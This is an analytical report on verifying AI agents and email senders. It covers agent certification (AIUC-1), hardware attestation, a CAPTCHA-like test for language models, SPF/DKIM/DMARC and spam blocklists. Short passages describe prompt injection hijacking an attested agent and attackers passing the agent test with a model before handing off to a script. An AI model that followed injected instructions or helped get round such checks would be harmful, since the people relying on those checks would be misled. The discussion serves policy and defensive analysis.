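Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning to anyone who certifies agents. They suggest certifying claims about an agent's tools, autonomy and data handling. A certificate could also cover the model's identity and test results. These claims vary widely in how easy they are to check and how long they stay true.

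| Claim | How to check it | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | Read its configuration and ask the services it connects to what access they have granted | When the operator adds a tool, which takes minutes |
| Level of autonomy | Inspect the step at which a human approves actions, and sample the logs | When the operator changes a setting, or reviewers start approving everything |
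| Handling of data | Audit storage and deletion, and plant marked records to see where they turn up | When the operator adds a supplier or a new kind of log |
| Identity of the model | Get a signed statement from the model's provider or from a secure chip | When the provider updates the model |
| Test results | Have an outsider repeat the tests | When the model, instructions or tools change, or somebody invents a new attack |

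SiteAdvisor used single-use email addresses as marked records. Planting such records can catch a leak, but no number of clean results proves that an operator kept no copy.

An agent's configuration is easier to check than its conduct, but it is a weaker guide to how the agent will behave. An agent that can only fill in forms can still enter false information. Chan and colleagues note that human oversight does not necessarily make an agent more trustworthy. Sometimes the receiving party can check the work instead of relying on a certificate. A company that hires a coding agent can test the code it delivers, whoever runs the agent, but a hotel taking a booking cannot test whether the guest will turn up.

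### What a secure chip can prove

An operator can claim to run one program and run another. Remote attestation is a way for hardware to settle the matter. It works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the operator starts the agent's software in a protected part of the chip's memory, the chip computes a hash of that software.
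3. The receiving party sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number: *s* = Sign(chip key, H(software), random number).
5. The receiving party checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of a program that somebody has reviewed.

If everything matches, the reviewed program started on a genuine chip, and the machine's owner could not have altered it without breaking the chip's protection. The hash can also cover the model file and the agent's standing instructions. Many operators, however, rent a model from another company and send it requests over the internet. They can attest their own software, but only the model's provider can attest the model.

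The hash describes the software as it was at startup. A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it reads afterwards, including any prompt injection, so hijacking an agent this way does not change its hash. If Anthropic had run its Philadelphia test on such hardware, the chip would have correctly attested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the faulty instructions, but the tip would still have been false.

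Hardware attestation depends on the few companies that make suitable chips. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from such chips more than once, and anyone who holds an extracted key can sign false attestations.

Several groups are building on the idea anyway. The Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-attested evidence about running agents (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes a pairing of the Eliza agent framework with secure hardware from Phala Network, which makes an agent's actions verifiable as it executes them. Such evidence could replace the operator's word about what is running, but a receiving party would still need other grounds for thinking that the agent will behave well.

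### Testing whether a model takes part

An operator could also register an agent and then use its key to sign junk requests from an ordinary script. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose a test for this, a kind of CAPTCHA that language models pass and simple scripts fail. They argue that requiring a model makes junk more expensive, because a model uses paid computing time to read and answer, much as a person uses attention.

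In their test, the site's software inserts randomly chosen facts into a secret template to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. It computes the answer to a question directly from those facts. The visitor gets only the report and the question, and has to find the answer by reading. The server takes about a third of a millisecond to prepare a challenge and check the response.

Xu and Li gave the same 100 challenges to eight language models, most of them small and cheap. The models got 772 of 800 answers right, or 96.5%. They used an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per challenge, which costs well under a cent, and their median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. A script that searched for text near the question's keywords got 21 right, and one that matched fixed patterns got 4.

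A script that solves 21% of challenges would get in about 69% of the time if a site allowed five attempts. Both scripts were fairly crude, and a determined spammer would write a better one. Xu and Li suggest discarding challenges that simple scripts can solve, and replacing the templates regularly so that nobody can reconstruct them from past challenges.

They also tried to recognise agents without a challenge, using the timing of requests, mouse movements and other signals that a site can observe. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent made 720 visits to a test shop. Four statistical classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks unseen in training, and the best labelled all 600 test visits correctly. The classifiers sometimes confused scripts with agents, but they made no errors involving people. The study is only a promising pilot, because it covered twelve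 people from one institute and a handful of tools.

Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker can use a model to pass the challenge and then hand the session to a script, so that one solved challenge covers thousands of requests. A site can issue challenges more often, but this also makes more work for honest agents. The test could help against floods of low-effort junk, but it doesn't show whose agent is visiting or what it intends, so a malicious agent can pass without cheating.

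### Certificates for agents in 2026

Most certificates that agent companies hold do not cover the agent itself. SOC 2, a type of audit report governed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), covers a supplier's general controls over its service. ISO 42001 covers a company's system for managing its AI. Certification lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

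AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the agent itself. The supplier chooses a product to certify and an auditor to examine its controls. According to Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, AIUC tests the product with attacks such as prompt injections and issues the certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified supplier Fin, says that a certificate takes about four to ten weeks to get and lasts 12 months if the supplier repeats the tests at least every three months.

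The AIUC-1 scheme is growing. The accounting firm Sensiba lists six auditors for it, including itself. KPMG (2026) put one of its agents through more than 900 tests and lists the legal AI company Harvey among the other certificate holders. In October 2026, the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accounting software company BlackLine announced its certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

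Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, sees several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what the certificate covers. Auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they examine. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the holders. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Six firms can audit, but only AIUC can issue the certificate, so it would become a gatekeeper if most large customers required it.

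A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. According to the research funder 3ie, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution. Because the researchers tested the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The only hard part of copying the scheme for AI agents would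 be finding someone to fund the pool.

Security audits may have the same problem. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and steering clients to auditors who approved anything, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. The accusers claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

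AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then stake their own capital on their judgement of the risk. TRUSTe had no such stake, as its terms forbade users to rely on its seal at all. But AIUC has this incentive only to the extent that it shares the losses, and The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that customers of the certified coding platform Lovable are covered through Lloyd's of London. Insurance also does little for a website that a certified agent floods with false reports, unless the policy covers third parties as well as the customer.

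Nobody appears to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified agents, and the evidence on conduct comes mostly from the suppliers. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, writes that Cursor's coding agents passed two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios, and directs readers to the company's trust portal for the detailed results. Outside testing can find real faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites safety problems that British and American government institutes found in models and that developers addressed before release. These findings support testing in general, but they are little help in judging whether certified agents are better than uncertified ones.

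Edelman could compare certified and uncertified sites because TRUSTe published its member list and SiteAdvisor tested members and non-members alike. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets companies add AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry, which provides part of a similar list for AI agents. A comparison would also need a programme that gives certified and uncertified agents the same tasks and the same opportunities to misbehave. The programme would have to run for years because early results could be unrepresentative. The current certificate holders are mostly established companies selling to careful corporate buyers, and TRUSTe's first 28 members had a perfect record.

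## Email authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email senders can prove where a message comes from without involving a certificate authority or an auditor. The owner of a domain publishes a few records in the DNS, and any receiving server can check incoming mail against them. Email originally had no such check, so for decades anyone could put any address in the "From" line and impersonate, for example, the recipient's bank.

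Since 2003, engineers have added SPF, DKIM and DMARC to deal with forged sender addresses. All three rely on statements that domain owners make about themselves, as do the signed web requests that some agents now send. Email is therefore a long-running test, with billions of users, of a system in which domain owners can issue proofs of identity without anyone having to approve them as issuers.

### One message, three checks

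An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address during delivery and return the message to it if delivery fails. The reader sees the address in the "From" line. The two can differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a company hires a newsletter service to send its email.

Suppose a hotel confirms a booking from bookings@harbourhotel.example. Its server has the network address 192.0.2.10 and gives bounces@mail.harbourhotel.example as the envelope address.

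The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server. The hotel has published a list of the servers that may send mail for mail.harbourhotel.example:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

The ending "-all" means no other server may send mail for the domain. The guest's mail provider takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up its SPF record and finds the sending server listed, so SPF passes. This check verifies only the envelope domain, which the guest never sees (Länge, Ballreich et al., *From Matrix to Metrics*).

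DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message. The hotel's server signs a hash of the text together with selected headers, including the "From" line:

*s* = Sign(hotel's private key, headers, H(text))

With DKIM, the hotel's mail server attaches a signature and the name of the signing domain, harbourhotel.example, to each email. The recipient's email provider fetches the hotel's public key from the DNS and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts of the email. But a criminal can write the hotel's address in the "From" line and sign with the key of a domain he owns, and that signature will also be valid.

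Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) catches this by comparing names. The provider takes the domain in the visible "From" line and asks whether SPF or DKIM passed for the same domain:

DMARC pass = (SPF pass and SPF domain ≈ visible domain) or (DKIM pass and signing domain ≈ visible domain)

By default, ≈ means that both names belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail.harbourhotel.example matches harbourhotel.example. A domain owner can require identical names, but nearly all find the looser rule sufficient, according to the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). The hotel's confirmation passes through both SPF and DKIM, although DMARC requires only one.

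The hotel's DMARC record also asks receivers to treat failures in a certain way:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@harbourhotel.example`

With a policy of "reject", the owner asks receivers to refuse the message. With "quarantine", she asks them to treat it as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder, and with "none", she expresses no preference. Each receiver decides for itself whether to follow the policy. The last part of the record gives an address for reports, which regularly summarize the mail that used the hotel's name. They help the owner find problems, such as a forgotten booking system that sends unsigned mail, before she switches to "reject".

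### The same message through a mailing list

Suppose the hotel's owner sends a message to a mailing list for local innkeepers. The list's server puts "[Innkeepers]" in front of the subject, adds a footer with an unsubscribe link, and sends the result to every member. The table compares the list's version with the direct message and with a forgery.

| | Sent directly | Sent through the list | Forged by a criminal |
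|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sender | harbourhotel.example | harbourhotel.example | harbourhotel.example |
| SPF | Passes for mail.harbourhotel.example | Passes for the list's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain |
| DKIM | Passes for harbourhotel.example | Hotel's signature fails, because the text has changed | Passes for the criminal's domain |
| Match with the visible sender | Both | Neither | Neither |
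| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Fail |

With these checks alone, a member's provider can't tell the owner's message from the forgery. If the provider follows the hotel's policy, it refuses both. The list's software may then treat the members' addresses as no longer working because of the refusals, and unsubscribe the members. Plain forwarding does less harm. When an alumni address passes mail on unchanged, SPF fails, but the DKIM signature usually remains valid.

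Mailing lists ran into this problem on a large scale in April 2014, when Yahoo adopted a reject policy to stop spammers from impersonating its users. AOL soon did the same. List operators responded by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with one at the list's own domain. Messages then pass DMARC, but the "From" line no longer shows recipients the author's address. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal" but accept that they will remain in use.

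The standard also forbids receivers from rejecting mail solely because of a domain's reject policy, and advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish one. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers are this careful and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

A more ambitious repair, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), dates from 2019. The list's server attaches a signed record of the checks the message passed on arrival, so a member's provider can see that the hotel's signature was valid before the list added its footer. But a spammer can sign a false record, so the provider still has to decide whether to trust the list. Doing that for thousands of lists and forwarders would have required a large reputation system, and nobody managed to build one. Providers that used ARC instead chose a small number of intermediaries to trust.

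*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposes retiring ARC and describes the main lesson from ARC as "Signatures Are Not Trust". Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* still required ARC on mailing-list messages in March 2026, but Google had dropped the requirement by August.

With DKIM2, the proposed replacement, each server that handles a message would add a numbered signature and record any changes it made (CaptainDNS, *DKIM2*). A receiver could then undo the list's changes and check the hotel's original signature instead of trusting the list. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), who work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, were still revising the draft in November, so lists will probably keep rewriting addresses for years.

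### From the first drafts to the mandates

The first drafts of SPF circulated in 2003, and Yahoo introduced DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, the next year. A group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal presented DMARC in 2012. Early studies reviewed by Länge and colleagues found DMARC on fewer than 5% of domains before 2019. SPF has been more widely adopted. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found it on 56.5% of them, including many that use it to declare that they send no mail.

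Adoption was slow partly because senders did the work while recipients got most of the benefit. Mail providers also could not refuse unauthenticated messages while so many honest senders still sent them, because users would have lost mail they wanted.

In 2017, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish DMARC with a reject policy within a year. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

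Large mailbox providers then put pressure on everyone else. Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, as Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports. Kumaran, a product manager at Gmail, also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, with Yahoo's support. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to do the following:

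- use both SPF and DKIM, with at least one of them matching the visible domain
- publish a DMARC record, for which a policy of "none" is enough
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

Yahoo introduced similar authentication rules in the same month, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Google enforced its rules gradually at first. On 3 November 2025, it warned that non-compliant mail would face "temporary and permanent rejections", though the requirements had not changed, as Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes.

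According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google told Forbes that the bulk-sender rules cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024. Google also counted 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail, which sells email authentication, itself observed that 2.5 million domains newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024.

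The mandates clearly changed what senders do, but it is much less clear how far they reduced spam. Google's count of unauthenticated messages falls both when a sender gives up and when a sender starts signing the same messages. Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year. Even if all 265 billion messages that dropped out of the count had been spam, they would have amounted to only about 5% of that.

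Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail users flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Wen, a senior director at Google, credits new security features, chiefly AI models trained to recognise spam and phishing, and does not mention the sender rules.

### Publishing a policy and enforcing one

DMARC policies are public, so anyone can count them. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin, who works for an email marketing firm, analyses daily DNS records for the million most popular domains. In *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, Chenard, who runs a company that sells email authentication, looks at nearly all of the top 100,000. Länge and colleagues, university researchers, scanned the top 100,000 daily from April to December 2025.

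| Study | Domains | Date | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce it | What counts as enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin | Top million | 18 July 2026 | 458,467 (46%) | 46.9% | Quarantine or reject, for all failing mail |
| Chenard | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 14 August 2026 | 58.1% | 64.0% | Quarantine or reject |
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 | 1 April 2025 | 55.6% | 47.0% of valid records | Quarantine or reject, for all failing mail and for subdomains too |

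The top 100,000 domains do better than the top million because popular domains tend to belong to larger organisations with staff to look after email. The studies' definitions matter at least as much. Until this year a domain owner could ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages, and Berezin leaves out owners who asked for less than 100%. Länge and colleagues also leave out domains that protect the main name but not its subdomains, because a criminal could send email from an invented address such as help@billing.harbourhotel.example. This probably accounts for much of the gap between their 47% and Chenard's 64%, although the two scans are sixteen months apart.

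By either definition, the owners of most popular domains do not ask anyone to stop forgeries. They do so for about 21% of the million domains in Berezin's data and about 37% of those in Chenard's sample. These figures count domains, not messages, and the companies that send the most mail may well be stricter than average.

Berezin found that the share of DMARC publishers that enforce had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The most common record in his data contains only a policy of "none". Nearly a fifth of all publishers (90,746 domains) use it, counting a version without the final semicolon. This record stops no forgeries and gives no address for reports, so the domain's owner receives no reports of them.

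The mandates help to explain this. Google requires a company to authenticate the mail it sends, and may refuse its newsletters if it doesn't. The DMARC policy deals with mail that other people send in the company's name, and here Google requires only that a record exist. According to Google's FAQ, a sender without one loses access to help with delivery problems, though the same page also lists an error code for slowing down such mail, so the penalty may be somewhat larger in practice. A sender that adopts a stricter policy than "none" gets nothing more from Google, and its own invoices may not arrive if it has overlooked a server that sends them.

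Some domain owners do tighten their policies. Of the 19,625 domains that Länge and colleagues first found with a weak policy and a reporting address, about 11% had reached quarantine or reject for all mail eight months later. But nearly a third of the domains that adopted DMARC during the study began with a weak policy and no reports, so their owners will have little information to guide them if they ever want to enforce it.

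Requiring "reject" would have stopped more forgeries, as it presumably did for US agencies, but it would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Rejecting failures is fairly safe for a government agency that sends mostly notices, but not for a university whose staff post to mailing lists. So "none" is sometimes the right policy, and full enforcement is a poor goal for the internet as a whole.

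The revised standard leaves that choice with domain owners. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as three documents on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026). DMARC is now a proposed standard, whereas the 2015 version was only informational. The revision drops the percentage setting, which receivers applied inaccurately unless it was 0 or 100, and adds a simple test mode. Receivers now identify an organisation's domain with at most eight DNS lookups instead of the Public Suffix List, a central file of endings such as .co.uk under which people can register names.

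### Spam that passes

A DMARC pass shows that a domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Like a web certificate, it does not show that the owner is honest. Someone who registers harbour-hotel-bookings.example can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and send the hotel's guests emails that pass. They can also use an unrelated domain and put "Harbour Hotel" in the display name, which is often all a phone shows. Herr and Levine list both tricks as outside DMARC's scope.

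Criminals routinely send mail that passes these checks. In its 2023 phishing report, the security company Cloudflare found that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Darktrace, another security company, reported that 70% of the phishing messages it detected in 2024 had passed DMARC. Both companies sell filters for mail that authentication lets through, and neither sees a random sample. Their counts may leave out forgeries that other systems had already refused, which would push the percentages up. Even so, most of the phishing they detected passed authentication, so a pass cannot serve as a test of good intent.

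Spammers were quick to adopt authentication. In 2004, when SPF was about a year old, the email security company CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks. A spammer with one server and one new domain can publish the right records in minutes, whereas a bank has to find every department and supplier that sends mail in its name, which Herr and Levine warn can take many months. The spammer also has more to gain if receivers treat a pass as a good sign. Edelman found the same kind of adverse selection among holders of TRUSTe's seal, even though TRUSTe, unlike SPF, examined applicants.

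### A name with a history

Authentication still helped, because it let receivers judge senders by their domain names. Mail providers had long tracked the behaviour of network addresses, but many senders may share one address, and a sender can move to another. A domain name stays the same when its owner changes servers, but before authentication a provider could not fairly hold a domain responsible for spam, since anybody could have forged its name.

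With DMARC, a provider can count complaints against a domain only when the messages pass DMARC's check. Forged messages then don't damage the hotel's reputation, and a spammer who authenticates builds up a record under his own domain. Kumaran says Gmail's 2022 requirement helped it block malicious mail "with higher precision", but he gives no figure.

Google tells bulk senders to keep reported spam below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%. For a domain sending 5,000 messages a day, that means fewer than 5 complaints on an ordinary day and fewer than 15 on the worst. A domain that exceeds the upper limit cannot get help with delivery until its rate has stayed below that limit for seven days in a row. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, so a sender cannot avoid the 5,000-message threshold for bulk senders by spreading mail across them. A domain that reaches the threshold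 once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

A spammer can still exploit a respected email provider's reputation. DKIM signatures do not cover the envelope's recipient, so he can open an account with the provider, send himself one message, and then send copies to a million strangers with the provider's signature intact. DKIM2 would prevent this by signing the source and destination of each message. Spammers could still abandon a ruined domain for a new one, so receivers also rely on reputation lists.

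### Large providers and small senders

Anyone can publish an SPF record or a DKIM key without permission, so email has no counterpart to the certificate authority. The companies that receive the mail hold the power. Google Workspace handles incoming mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept any, and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%, according to Berezin. The next provider he could identify has 1.9%. The share of domains that run their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. These figures cover organisations with their own domains, so they leave out most personal accounts. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024, according to Wen.

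Critics argue that the mandates strengthened large email providers and made sending email harder for small senders. The criticism has some merit, because Google and Yahoo announced rules for the whole industry without needing anyone's agreement, and each new requirement gives senders another reason to pay a large provider to handle their email. Chenard found DMARC on 89.4% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft and 80.6% of those that use Google, compared with 58.1% overall, but he cautions that this does not show the providers caused the difference.

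But the concentration is older than the mandates. Jukka Ruohonen, commenting on Berezin's article, pointed to his own finding that Google and Microsoft handled mail for about a quarter of popular domains in 2019. Berezin puts them at 38.6% now and estimates that their share has grown by roughly two points a year. The methods differ, and two measurements cannot show whether growth sped up after February 2024. Companies also had many other reasons to stop running their own mail servers, such as the cost of filtering spam.

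The bulk-sender rules do not apply to most small senders. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, wrote in another comment that Gmail usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail claims he is on a blocklist. His servers handle fewer than ten domains, so he is very unlikely to send 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. His trouble seems to come from the providers' private judgements of his reputation, which a correct signature does not determine.

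Those judgements let Google cut a sender off from a large part of the world's mailboxes, even if the sender passes every authentication check. Google accepts requests to reconsider, but only from bulk senders that meet all its requirements, so a family mail server is too small to qualify.

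## Blocklists and the price of a new identity

Gmail receives enough mail to judge most senders from its own records. A small mail server receives too little for that, so many administrators consult a blocklist, a shared list of network addresses or domain names that somebody has connected with spam or other abuse. Unlike a certificate or a seal, which its holder must apply for, a blocklist allows everyone by default until somebody objects.

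In 1997, the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a blocklist of addresses that had sent them spam, according to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010). They soon published it through the DNS so that any mail server could query it. By 2012, there were more than 700 public lists, according to *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012).

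### One lookup

Suppose the hotel's mail server, at 192.0.2.10, connects to a guest's mail provider. The provider uses Zen, a combined list from an organisation called Spamhaus. Its server reverses the four parts of the address, adds the name of the list, and looks up the result as if it were a domain:

`10.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org`

The reply looks like a network address but is really a code. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* gives the meanings:

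| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No such name | The address is not on the list |
| 127.0.0.2 | Spamhaus connects the address with spammers or services that support them |
| 127.0.0.3 | Spamhaus's software has linked the address to low-reputation mail |
| 127.0.0.4 | The address seems to belong to an infected computer |
| 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 | The address should not send mail directly, for example because it is a home connection |
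| 127.255.255.254 | Error: the query came through a public DNS service |

The lookup usually takes a few milliseconds, and the provider can refuse the message before scanning it. The sender then gets a notice with the reason. A more cautious provider treats a listing as one factor in a spam score. Lists of domains work the same way, except that the server does not reverse the name.

### How a listing begins and ends

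Many listings start with a spam trap, an email address that no person uses and that never signed up for anything. Bulk mail sent to it is almost certainly unsolicited. Spamhaus's software watches traps and working mail servers for patterns typical of infected computers, and its investigators add other addresses by hand. List keepers hide their traps so that spammers can't avoid them. Lewis and Sergeant accept this secrecy, although it means a sender may not see all the evidence against it.

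Lewis and Sergeant recommend that most listings expire automatically. They also favour removing an address on request with no questions asked, at least from automated lists, which will soon add it again if the abuse continues. Spamhaus is stricter with its manual list. Only the internet provider responsible for the address can request removal, and it must explain how it solved the problem. Spamhaus alone decides whether to remove the address. For its list of home connections, Spamhaus rejects removal requests sent from free email accounts such as Gmail.

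### Who runs Spamhaus

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998. It is now a non-profit based in Andorra and says it protects 4.5 billion people. Small non-commercial mail servers can query its data for free, and a commercial partner sells the data to large users. Spamhaus' history, *Protecting users since 1998*, gives 2001 as the start of its manual list and 2010 as the start of its domain list. It also describes a 2013 attack that flooded Spamhaus with more than 300 gigabits of traffic per second, apparently in revenge for its listings.

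Mail administrators, not Spamhaus, decide whether to block a message. They choose which lists to use and what to do about a match, so Lewis and Sergeant hold them responsible for the result. They can also drop a list by changing one line of configuration, which is a check on careless list keepers. Browser users have no equally easy option when they disagree with a root programme. But if the figure of 4.5 billion is roughly right, a Spamhaus listing can cut a sender off from much of the world's email, which makes Spamhaus a gatekeeper in practice.

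### What lists miss and whom they hit

Hundreds of blocklists exist, and they often disagree about who the bad senders are. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 lists of suspicious addresses every hour from December 2017 to July 2018 and sorted them by type of abuse. Only a few overlapped substantially. Even among lists of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, one had 361,004 addresses and another had 1,572. The lists probably differ because each list keeper watches a different part of the internet and so catches different attacks.

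Paying for data does not fix this. *A different cup of TI?* compares two leading vendors of threat data and finds that their lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average, even for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. When both vendors listed the same entry, one did so about a month after the other. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) checks three free domain lists against real traffic from June 2025 and finds that two of the lists had no matches in common, which is less surprising because one covers phishing and scams and the other covers malware.

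A month is far too slow for phishing. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that the average phishing campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Spamhaus rebuilds its manual list every five minutes, so it can publish an address quickly, but noticing the attack takes longer. A sender on one list can also still reach networks whose administrators use another.

Blocklists also block people who have done nothing wrong, because many users can share one address. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues examined 151 public blocklists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020) and found reused addresses on 53–60% of them. A single listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days.

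The potential harm is larger than that. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of a company that delivers web content worldwide for addresses shared by many people. Requests from one household rise and fall erratically, while those from a crowd follow a smooth daily wave. The researchers counted an address as massively shared if its traffic had a dominant daily cycle and a curve made from three simple waves explained more than 70% of the variation. In a test on one American network, the combined traffic of 75 subscribers was enough to pass that threshold consistently.

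Fewer than 2% of active addresses in the older but still common IPv4 format met the test, but they carried over 40% of the traffic. Their share of traffic grew between January 2024 and October 2025. Hsu and colleagues did not check how many of these addresses were on blocklists, but a list keeper who adds one may block hundreds or thousands of people because of one customer's infected laptop.

### Lawsuits and accusations of extortion

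In 2006 e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company run by David Linhardt, sued Spamhaus, then a British organisation, for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus first appeared in court, then stopped defending itself. The judge entered a default judgment of $11,715,000 for e360, based on Linhardt's own statement, and issued an injunction. When e360 asked him to make Spamhaus explain why it was not in contempt for ignoring the injunction, he refused, in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2006), but left e360 free to ask again.

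An appeal court upheld the default judgment in 2007 but sent the damages back for a proper hearing. Linhardt then raised his claim to $135 million, although his companies' combined profits had totaled $332,000 over five years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The judge awarded $27,002. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011), the appeal court cut that to $3 because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit. Spamhaus (2011) celebrated the end of a "baseless" judgment.

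The case supports blocklists less strongly than the three-dollar award suggests. Spamhaus had defaulted, so five years of litigation ended without a court deciding whether e360 was a spammer. Hamilton correctly noted that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", but the lower court had found that the listing ended e360's contracts with three customers.

A broader complaint is that blocklists are coercive by design. *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) argues that extortion becomes possible when one party keeps a list and another uses it without being accountable to the people it blocks. People who share IP addresses or use privacy networks such as Tor then have to worry about their reputation with companies they have never dealt with.

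List keepers reply that they publish opinions, which administrators are free to ignore. They now reject charging for removal, though some lists used to demand a fee or a charitable donation. Lewis and Sergeant thought this came "perilously close" to extortion and advised administrators not to use such lists. Spamhaus never charges for removal and warns that anyone offering to arrange removal for a fee is running a scam.

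This answers the accusation about money but not the one about pressure. Spamhaus also lists services that knowingly keep spammers as customers, so a hosting company that wants its mail delivered has a strong reason to drop anyone Spamhaus considers a spammer. This pressure is probably one of the main reasons blocklists work, since a spammer without a host cannot send much. But it also means an honest company listed by mistake can lose its internet service as well as have its mail blocked.

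### When a list shuts down

Administrators tend to set up a mail server to use a blocklist and then forget about it, so servers keep sending queries long after a list has closed. To stop this traffic, some list keepers answered that every address on the internet was listed, which made servers still using the list reject all their mail. Other list keepers deleted every entry, which let all the spam through. An abandoned list can also cause trouble if its domain name expires. In one case, the new owner set up the domain to answer every query with the address of a web server, which mail servers could mistake for a listing.

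A simple test catches most of these failures. Every working list of IPv4 addresses should include 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1, so a server that checks both can detect whether the list has emptied or now covers every address. Levine recommends checking regularly, and Lewis and Sergeant ask list keepers to give at least a month's warning before closing. A working list can still cause an outage, because some mail servers treat any reply, including Spamhaus's error codes, as a listing.

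### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

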